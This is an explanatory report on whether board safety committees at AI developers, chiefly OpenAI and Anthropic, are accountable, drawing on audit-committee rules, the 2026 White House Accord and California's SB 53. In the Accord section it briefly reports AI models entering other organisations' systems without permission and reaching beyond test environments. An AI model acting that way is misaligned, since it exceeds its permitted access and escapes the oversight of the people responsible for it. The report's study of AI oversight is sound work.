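# Board safety committees at AI developers: whether written charters and public reports make them accountable

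## What a committee charter and a committee report are, and where the model comes from

A board safety committee is a group of a company's directors who oversee the dangers of the AI systems the company builds. Some AI developers already have one, and the terms of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, include a board committee. Outsiders who want to know whether such a committee does its work usually ask for a written charter, which sets out the committee's purpose and powers, and a published report, normally annual, on what it did.

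US companies that sell shares to the public have produced charters and reports for their audit committees (the directors who oversee financial reporting and the external audit) for about 25 years, and most of the evidence on whether these documents work comes from those committees. The hardest cases for an AI developer's safety committee instead concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparably severe harm, which would fall largely on people outside the company. How much of the experience with audit committees applies to safety committees depends partly on what the two documents contain, and on how much the documents alone made audit committees accountable.

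### Boards, committees and independent directors

Shareholders own a company and elect directors, who form its board. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the managers who run the business day to day. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so the board gives work that needs more time or special knowledge to committees, small groups of directors who look into a matter and report back.

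A committee of executives would be checking its own work, so stock exchanges want the directors on the most important committees to be independent of management. The New York Stock Exchange's current listing manual (NYSE, 2026) combines an open-ended test with several fixed ones. The board must determine that the director has no material relationship with the company. Regardless of the board's view, a director is not independent if he or she worked for the company within the last three years, or received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it, excluding directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. The same applies to a current employee of another firm whose yearly dealings with the company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue in any of the last three years.

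Owning a lot of the company's stock does not by itself disqualify a director. That is probably fine for financial reporting, since a large shareholder loses money when reported profits turn out to be false. It is less clearly fine when the people at risk hold no shares and the director gains from faster growth.

In 1978, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told Congress that a committee whose members share management's interests might be worse than none, because it creates "the appearance of an effective body while lacking the substance". The SEC's *Audit Committee Disclosure*, the December 1999 rule that created the modern committee report, includes the remark.

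According to *Audit Committee Charter*, guidance from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), any committee charter describes the committee's role, structure, responsibilities, membership requirements and scope of authority. A company's certificate of incorporation is sometimes also called its charter, and OpenAI has a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, but neither is a committee charter. A committee report describes how the committee carried out the duties in its charter.

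### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" so loosely that almost any published document can seem to provide it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens complained in 2007 that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which people have in mind when they praise an official for being open and responsible. The mechanism is what matters for charters and reports, because one can check whether it exists.

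Bovens argues that people are held to account only if they could face consequences, and that otherwise they are merely providing information. Some scholars disagree and think reporting and debate are enough, without any possibility of sanctions. Bovens's requirement is fairly easy to meet, though. The consequences don't have to be imposed in a given case, they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

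Transparency alone does not pass the test, because a company can publish a document without any particular forum scrutinising it. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but he excludes an actor who is free to give any account it likes. A voluntary committee report could fit either description, depending on whether the company can leave out the embarrassing parts, or withhold the whole report, in a bad year.

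### How audit committees came by both documents

The SEC had encouraged companies to form audit committees of independent directors since 1940. By the late 1990s it was worried about "earnings management", which meant distorting a company's true performance to meet the market's expectations. The New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers sponsored a Blue Ribbon Committee on audit committees, which reported in February 1999. In October 1999 the SEC proposed new rules based largely on that committee's recommendations. In its proposal, the SEC (1999) pointed to 30 enforcement actions that it had just brought against 68 individuals and companies over the accounts of 15 public companies.

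The SEC did not adopt the Blue Ribbon Committee's boldest recommendation, that each audit committee state its belief that the company's financial statements were fairly presented under accounting principles. The SEC feared that this would expose directors to lawsuits, and proposed a weaker statement, on whether the audit committee's discussions had made its members aware of any material misstatement or omission. Companies and their advisers objected that even this would lead qualified people to resign or refuse to serve. The final rule required only a statement of whether the audit committee had recommended that the board include the financial statements in the annual report. Each successive version had audit committees say less about the accounts themselves and more about procedure. The Lipton Archive's *SEC Adopts Final Rules and Approves NYSE Rules on Audit Committee Effectiveness* (1999),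 a law-firm memo from that December, described the outcome as a repudiation of the "more extreme recommendations".

A reasonable argument for the retreat was that part-time directors cannot redo an audit. The Blue Ribbon Committee itself conceded that they could do little more than question and assess the information they received. The SEC also argued that the new report should reduce directors' risk of liability, since courts applying the "business judgment rule" defer to directors who inform themselves before they decide. Still, the SEC confirmed that a committee would have to disclose whether certain discussions took place, but not what was said.

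The SEC required companies to tell shareholders whether their audit committee had a charter and, if so, to attach a copy to the proxy statement (the document shareholders receive before they vote on directors) at least once every three years. It did not require a charter or dictate its contents. Several commenters predicted boilerplate, and the SEC replied that some repetition was inevitable and encouraged companies to tailor the text. The stock exchanges made charters mandatory through listing rules that the SEC approved in the same month.

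After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave audit committees real powers. It made the committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the external auditor, let it hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and required it to set up a channel for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the rule that put this into effect, requires exchanges to refuse to list companies that do not comply. The SEC approved section 303A of the New York Stock Exchange's manual, which now contains the charter requirement, in November 2003 (SEC, 2004).

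### What the documents contain today

Under section 303A.07 of the NYSE manual, an audit committee needs at least three members, all independent and all financially literate, and one of them must have accounting or financial management expertise. Its charter must cover the committee's purpose, its duties and an annual evaluation of its own performance. The purpose includes helping the board oversee the integrity of the financial statements, legal compliance, the external auditor's independence and the internal audit function. Among the duties, the committee must:

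- review the annual and quarterly statements with management and the auditor, in an actual meeting and not by polling members;
- meet management, the internal auditors and the external auditor separately from time to time;
- go over any difficulties the auditor ran into, including limits on access to information and significant disagreements with management;
- report regularly to the full board.

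The company must post the charter on its website. Under the manual, the chief executive and senior managers assess and manage the company's exposure to risk, while the committee discusses the guidelines and policies by which they do so. Safety committees inherit this division of duties. A committee can fully perform its part without ever deciding whether a particular risk is acceptable.

The report is much thinner. Its contents come from Item 407(d) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for non-financial disclosure. In the version in force in August 2026, which appears in the eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, the committee must state whether it has:

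1. reviewed and discussed the audited financial statements with management;
2. discussed with the auditor the matters that auditing rules require them to discuss;
3. received the auditor's written disclosures about its independence, and discussed that independence with the auditor;
4. recommended, on the basis of those steps, that the board include the statements in the annual report.

The committee members' names appear below the report. Unless the company chooses otherwise, the report does not count as "soliciting material" or as "filed" with the SEC. It is therefore not subject to the antifraud provisions of the proxy rules or to section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets investors sue over misleading filings. The company must also disclose elsewhere how many times the committee met and describe the board's role in overseeing risk.

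The audit committee report in Apple's proxy statement is a typical example. The committee confirms that it reviewed and discussed the statements with management, discussed the required matters with the auditor, Ernst & Young, received the firm's letter on independence and recommended the statements for the annual report. A reader learns that the conversations happened. He or she does not learn which accounting question was hardest, or whether anyone changed anything as a result. (Some of this is available elsewhere, since auditors of large US companies have had to describe "critical audit matters" in their own reports since 2019. But the auditor writes that part, and it reveals little about the directors.)

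The SEC's consultation paper *Possible Revisions To Audit Committee Disclosures* (2015) recorded the view that the SEC's rules might not give investors enough information to evaluate a committee's performance. *Enhancing the Audit Committee Report*, by a group of US governance organisations called the Audit Committee Collaboration, also argued for fuller reporting. Companies may report more than the minimum, but the four compulsory statements have not changed in substance since 1999.

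British committees have to disclose more. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code's "comply or explain" rule, a company either follows a provision or publishes its reasons for departing from it. Since the 2012 edition, the Code has called for the annual report to describe the significant issues that the audit committee considered in relation to the financial statements, and how it addressed them. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the Code and regulates auditors, included this in its *Audit Committees and the External Audit: Minimum Standard* in 2023, and the 2024 Code refers companies to that standard. The standard also says that the report should give the reasons if shareholders asked for the audit to examine a particular matter and were refused.

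In September 2014 the supermarket chain Tesco announced that it had overstated its expected half-year profit by an estimated £250 million, mainly because of how it had booked "commercial income", the payments it receives from suppliers for things like promotions and sales volumes. In the next annual report, the audit committee listed commercial income among the significant issues it had considered and described its response. Investors could question that account at the annual meeting and check it against later events. The example is weak evidence that such reports prevent trouble, because this entry came after the overstatement, and a committee chooses which issues to call significant and describes its own handling of them.

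### Which parts of accountability they supply

Set against Bovens's definition, the two documents cover different ground and leave some of it bare.

| Element | Charter | Report | Must come from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor and forum | Management answers to the committee, and the committee to the board | Directors address shareholders | A forum for people who hold no shares |
| Obligation to explain | Duty to report to the board | Only if a law or listing rule compels publication | The law or listing rule |
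| Explanation | A list of duties to explain against | US: steps taken. UK: issues and responses as well | Evidence that the account is true |
| Questions | Committee can question managers and auditors | None | Shareholder meetings, regulators, courts, the press |
| Judgement | A yardstick | Some material to judge by | Someone with the knowledge to use it |
| Consequences | None for the directors beyond self-evaluation | None | Votes, delisting, enforcement, lawsuits |

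The charter matters mostly inside the company, where it makes the committee a forum to which managers must answer. For outsiders, it is mainly a standard for judging the report. A US report that confirms four steps barely explains anything in Bovens's sense. A UK report comes closer, because saying how the committee addressed an issue at least begins to justify its conduct. Neither the charter nor the report lets outsiders ask questions or imposes consequences for a bad answer.

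Audit committees work adequately because other checks support them. An outside firm examines the accounts, an exchange can delist the company, and shareholders vote on the directors. The SEC put the committee's report in the proxy statement because it could bear on that vote. A private AI developer can copy the charter and the report word for word, but doing so doesn't give it these checks.

Even for listed companies, the federal rules that support committee reporting may be weakening. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, which contains Item 407, aimed at removing immaterial and prescriptive requirements. The SEC also proposed on 16 September 2026 to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders place proposals in a company's proxy statement, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8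 And Modernization Of Proxy Solicitation Rules* (2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal, a shareholder who wants to put a demand for a fuller committee report on the company's ballot will need a right to do so under state law or the company's bylaws, and many companies' bylaws may not contain one.

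## What AI developers' safety committees are mandated to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board committee for the safety of their models. The most informative public documents on what these committees may do were written for other purposes, so working out their powers takes some effort. The main document is, for OpenAI, an agreement that closed a state review of its restructuring and, for Anthropic, the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public.

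### Where the mandates are written

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept control because it can appoint and remove the business's directors. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI wanted assurances that California and Delaware would not object. It signed a memorandum of understanding, dated 27 October 2025, with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published the next day, lists nearly identical commitments on the safety committee.

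Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its authority comes from a "unanimous written consent" dated 15 September 2024, a resolution that all the directors sign without meeting. Because the business operates through a separate legal entity, the nonprofit and the business must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.

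OpenAI must send that contract, and any material amendment, to the Attorney General. The memorandum does not require it to publish the contract, the consent or a committee charter. Unless OpenAI publishes them, outsiders have only the one clause of the consent that the memorandum quotes. They also cannot tell how strong the approval right is, because paragraph 9 describes it as "consistent with current practice", and only insiders know what that practice was.

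Anthropic has a board safety and risk committee that "helps oversee" model safety and security, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a Fortune article based on the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its exhibits. US companies file this document before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a registration statement, which should make it more reliable than a company blog post. But if "helps oversee" is close to the filing's own wording, the phrase is so vague that it would probably be true of any committee that met at all.

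| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sits | Chair must be on the nonprofit's board and off the business's board | Two directors as of October 2026 |
| Scope | Safety and security processes in developing and deploying models | Model safety and security |
| Information | Briefings from management; chair sees what the business's board sees | None reported |
| Stopping a release | Yes, even if risk thresholds permit it | None reported; the chief executive and one officer normally decide |
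| Staff | None of its own; the nonprofit can call on the business's staff | None reported |
| Publication | None by the committee; the business reports yearly on its mission | None reported |

### Members and their duties

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The memorandum specifies a board position only for the chair, who must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the business's. At least one other director had to meet the same requirement within a year of the restructuring.

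Everyone else, including the other members of the committee, may sit on both boards. A director who does oversees a company whose success he or she is also responsible for. Paragraph 21 addresses this through annual training on the duties such directors owe to each board, which seems a mild remedy. Paragraph 16 requires the business to have audit and risk, compensation, and nominating committees with only independent directors. OpenAI also calls its safety committee independent, but the memorandum does not require the committee's ordinary members to be independent.

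Paragraph 8 may matter more than any rule on membership. It describes a provision in the business's certificate of incorporation that requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The provision also covers the safety committee's decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and there is no such exception on its prospectus cover. It describes a looser duty for its directors, who must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

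OpenAI's wording is clearly the stronger of the two, but it is less clear how much it constrains anyone in practice. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a fast release serves that mission. A director who mainly wanted the revenue could make the same argument, and that motive would be hard to prove.

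Anthropic's committee had two members at the time of the filing, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. They were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he has experience seeking regulators' approval for products that can be dangerous. Neither man made his career in AI research. A committee of two would also be too small to serve as an audit committee under the New York Stock Exchange's rules.

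### What the committees can find out

The consent gives OpenAI's committee oversight of processes and practices for developing and deploying models, so its scope includes training and internal testing as well as finished products. But as with audit committees, the emphasis is on processes, so the committee need not form a view on whether a model is safe.

In 2024 OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It also promised that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release, and would meet people from the safety and security teams. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum later gave the chair the right to attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees. He receives everything the business regularly sends its directors, plus any other information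 it shares with them about AI safety and security.

These rights are useful, especially to a chair who has no seat on the business's board, but they depend on what executives choose to report to the business's directors. If executives don't tell the directors about an alarming test result, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to see it. The memorandum does not give the committee an outside auditor or an anonymous channel for employees, both of which audit committees can use to get information without going through management. Contact with the safety teams is the nearest substitute, but OpenAI did not promise that managers would be absent from those conversations.

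Paragraph 13 lets the nonprofit call on the business for employees, research, models and operational support, free of charge, to the extent it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could in principle obtain a capable research team this way, but the researchers would still be employees of the business they were checking. The memorandum has no clause letting the committee hire outside advisers, which audit committees can do.

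According to Sharma, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. He does not say whether the safety and risk committee sees the analysis before the company decides what to do.

### Whether they can stop a release

Paragraph 11 confirms that OpenAI's committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release. If those thresholds bound the committee, management could answer an objection by pointing out that the model had passed its tests. The wording is also firmer than that of the 2024 announcement, under which the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. Audit committees, by contrast, leave decisions about risk to managers.

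Paragraph 11 specifically mentions halting a release, but a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or if it breaks out of a test environment. Whether the committee can halt training or internal use depends on how far "mitigation measures" and the contractual approval right extend. The memorandum also does not state that the committee must vote before each release, and a committee that never objected to anything would be within its mandate.

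The power may also be easier to remove than it looks. It rests on a resolution of the nonprofit's board, and a board can ordinarily amend its own resolutions. The directors would have to give the California Attorney General advance notice before materially narrowing the committee's authority. That notice would give the state time to object but no veto, and the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve any dispute under the memorandum.

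Sharma reports that at Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. They do so under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The company decides on development and deployment case by case, and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both explicitly approve the company's Risk Report.

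It is sensible to require approval from the full board and the Trust when the case relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, because "someone else will do it anyway" is the argument most likely to appeal to people in a race. But the executives write the case, so they presumably have a large say in whether it "relies heavily" on that comparison. In Sharma's account, the safety and risk committee has no separate role in the approval. Anthropic's board could overrule its chief executive on any release, as any board could, but it does not need a safety committee to do so.

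Sharma thinks investors should also ask whether a company can afford to stop. He suggests that the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. A rough calculation is possible for Anthropic. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that the company owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them. Spread evenly, that is between $11 billion and $16 billion every 90 days. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and would presumably keep selling its existing models, so it could probably afford to hold one model back for a quarter. Pressure to release would more likely come from customers, the share price and competitors' recent launches.

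### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main structural safeguard is the Trust, which sits outside the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a special class of stock, Class T, at the close of its Series C funding round, and gave it to the Trust. The stock lets the trustees elect and remove a growing number of directors, with a majority due within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the stock carries no right to profits. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined.

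The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would act. This is slower than having a committee halt the release, but a board majority can also dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. Boards normally choose their committees' members, so the Trust also has some indirect influence over the safety and risk committee.

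How secure the majority is depends on one seat. An NPR report, reposted as Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), counts four of the seven directors as the Trust's. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a more detailed breakdown:

- The Trust elects three directors on its own.
- Other shareholders elect three, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of those votes.
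- The Trust nominates the seventh, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the nominating committee. The Trust is meant to guard against management's influence, yet its power over the board has allowed a senior manager onto the committee that must approve the deciding director. The arrangement does at least stop the founders from filling that seat themselves. But in a dispute over safety, the Trust could rely on only the three votes it controls outright.

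The founders' votes come from a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters. They could also abolish the Trust, which according to the NPR report would take the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a fight over an important safety decision, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Mowshowitz reached much the same conclusion from the filing. He also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

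Unanimity among seven people is hard to reach, and these founders have staked their reputations on safety. Still, each of them owns stock worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. OpenAI's history suggests that financial interests like these can undermine a board's legal power. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board had the legal power to do so, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

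Ordinary shareholders have little ability to defend the Trust. Sharma reports that to sue under the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year and keep it throughout the litigation. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Reuters gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 10% holding would be worth about $75 billion even if half of the company's stock carried no votes. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding entity can also enforce the agreement, but the last two are the parties the Trust would most be expected to restrain.

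### What the public and the state get to see

Paragraph 17 of OpenAI's memorandum requires the business, not the safety committee, to report publicly at least once a year. The reports must "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", which a company could do without mentioning the committee. A company is also unlikely to use a report meant to show progress to disclose that the committee asked for a delay and did not get one.

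OpenAI is more accountable to state authorities than to the public. Delaware law makes the Attorney General the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and in OpenAI's case the Delaware Department of Justice takes those to be "all of humanity". The Attorney General can therefore ask questions on behalf of people who own no shares, which is roughly the forum that audit committees lack. California's memorandum also requires members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet that state's Attorney General twice a year, and senior people from the business to be available every quarter.

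Somewhat strangely, that list omits the Safety and Security Committee. The Attorney General could presumably ask to see Kolter, but no clause entitles the office to regular updates from the committee, which makes the safety decisions. The state can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review major corporate changes, such as a new controlling owner or a different mission, but the terms do not mention reviews of a model. A lawyer in the Attorney General's office who receives a technical justification for a release may have no good way of judging it.

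The published governance summary in Anthropic's filing describes no equivalent agreement, and the company's public benefit purpose gives outsiders only a vague standard to hold it to. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought the company had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Going public adds some disclosure, including the standard audit committee report. But the SEC's rule does not extend to safety committees, so investors will get no similar yearly confirmation that directors discussed the models with the Frontier Red Team.

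### What twelve developers commit to in their safety frameworks

Most large developers have written more about how they manage dangerous models than about what their directors do. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which are company policies on identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

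The assessment used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas, one of which was risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones such as "we will". One researcher gave the initial governance scores, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

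| Developer | Overall score | Risk governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Governance had the largest gap between developers' typical commitments and the best existing ones. The median score was 20%, but a company that matched the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This suggests that a lack of knowledge isn't the main problem. Naming a responsible executive is much easier than estimating how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic was far ahead of the others at 75%. Seven of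 the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or veto over important actions such as pausing development.

The rankings call for some caution. The researchers work at SaferAI, which, as they disclose, helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came second on governance. They also scored commitments rather than conduct, and note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety document its framework had led people to expect. Other raters using a wider range of evidence disagreed about some companies. For example, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% here.

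The scores are especially hard to apply to board committees because the researchers read only the frameworks. The powers in OpenAI's memorandum with California would count only where its framework repeated them, so OpenAI's 35% probably understates what its committee can do on paper. Anthropic's 49% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues had warned that developers who measure their own risks against their competitors' could end up weakening standards together. Anthropic's current policy allows that comparison and requires the board and the Trust to sign off when the company relies on it heavily.

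## What governments require of board oversight and public reporting

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general binds only OpenAI. Governments have made few demands about directors that apply to the leading developers as a group. Only one US document calls for all the leading developers to have a board safety committee, and it is voluntary. The binding laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents.

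### The Accord's four layers

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord at the White House with President Trump. It is 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter post hostile to it. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the important passages ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). These passages set out four "layers of controls and audits", each with a fairly close counterpart in financial reporting.

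| Layer in the Accord | Counterpart in financial reporting | Missing from the Accord's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment | Internal control over financial reporting | A yearly published assessment by management |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | Internal audit | Professional standards for the work |
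| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The outside audit firm | Common standards, a published opinion and a regulator that inspects the firm |
| An independent committee of the board | The audit committee | A charter, a test of independence and the power to hire the auditor |

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models' "alignment", meaning roughly whether they behave as their developers intend. They must also ensure that models do not hack into other systems. This last requirement follows several incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

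Audit committees choose the audit firm, so managers cannot pick a lenient one. Under the Accord, the company "partners" with an auditor and the committee receives the auditor's reports, so managers can still choose the auditor.

An audit committee discusses how managers handle risk, but the Accord's committee has the harder job of having to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Taken literally, that requires the authority to order managers to fix problems, which the Accord does not mention. Nor does the Accord prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, but a company whose committee can only ask questions could also claim to comply.

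### What the text leaves out

The Accord does not require a committee charter or a committee report. According to the National Law Review, it also has no penalties, no supervising agency, no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, and no duty to publish what they find. There is no common standard for testing models either. Business Standard notes that the companies have only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

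In Bovens's terms, the Accord makes managers answer to the committee but gives the directors no outside forum to answer to. A company could assign the work to an existing committee, write down none of its duties and never mention it again. The Accord also doesn't settle whether directors count as "independent" if they also sit on the board of the business they oversee, as most members of OpenAI's committee may do.

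Earlier promises were even vaguer. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies committed to "accountable governance structures" and public transparency but did not say which body would be accountable to whom, as FE News reported in *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. In August 2026 the administration and the developers agreed on a voluntary framework for federal review of models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that its contents were secret. The Accord is at least public, so anyone can read it and ask a company which directors sit on the committee.

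Sources disagree about how much the Accord adds to what the companies were already doing. AI Central claims that every signatory already has all four layers. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the commitments do not appear to go much further than existing ones, citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier promises to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

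AI Central's version is probably too strong. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of their twelve safety frameworks a score of zero on internal audit. All six signatories were among the twelve, so at least one of them had committed to nothing resembling the Accord's second layer. (It may have had such a team without mentioning it in the framework.)

### The dates set in December

AI Central also complained that the Accord had no deadlines, which was true until 3 December 2026. On that day members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI, and the White House announced several dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed:

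- by 31 December 2026, to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. This commitment is worded more softly than those on the team and the auditor, although a meeting is much easier to arrange than an audit of a frontier model.

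A committee created to meet the January date cannot have chosen an auditor whom the company hired in December. OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees that could choose the auditor, but only if managers let them. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so a committee that meets on time may have little but plans to review. The reported terms do not require a company to name its committee's members or publish their conclusions, so outsiders may learn only that a meeting took place.

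### The developers' own standards body

The companies could supply some of the missing standards. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

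Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds, from follow-up reports, that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order on the subject failed to win enough support within the administration.

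Certification would help with one of the Accord's worst gaps, which is that a company can hire anyone as its auditor. But the comparison with FINRA overstates the power a purely voluntary body would have. US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. A developer that disliked a voluntary body's ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

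### What the binding rules demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure that people carry it out. The law does not require a board committee, and a company could satisfy this clause by describing a committee of executives.

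SB 53's whistleblower provisions do mention directors. A large developer must give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns about catastrophic risk, and must share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing does not see that complaint. The channel resembles the one audit committees have for complaints, and partly makes up for the lack of one in OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general. However, the information goes to directors in general, and the law does not require them to do anything specific with it.

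Companies covered by SB 53 must also publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part. They send separate, unpublished summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law does not require audits.

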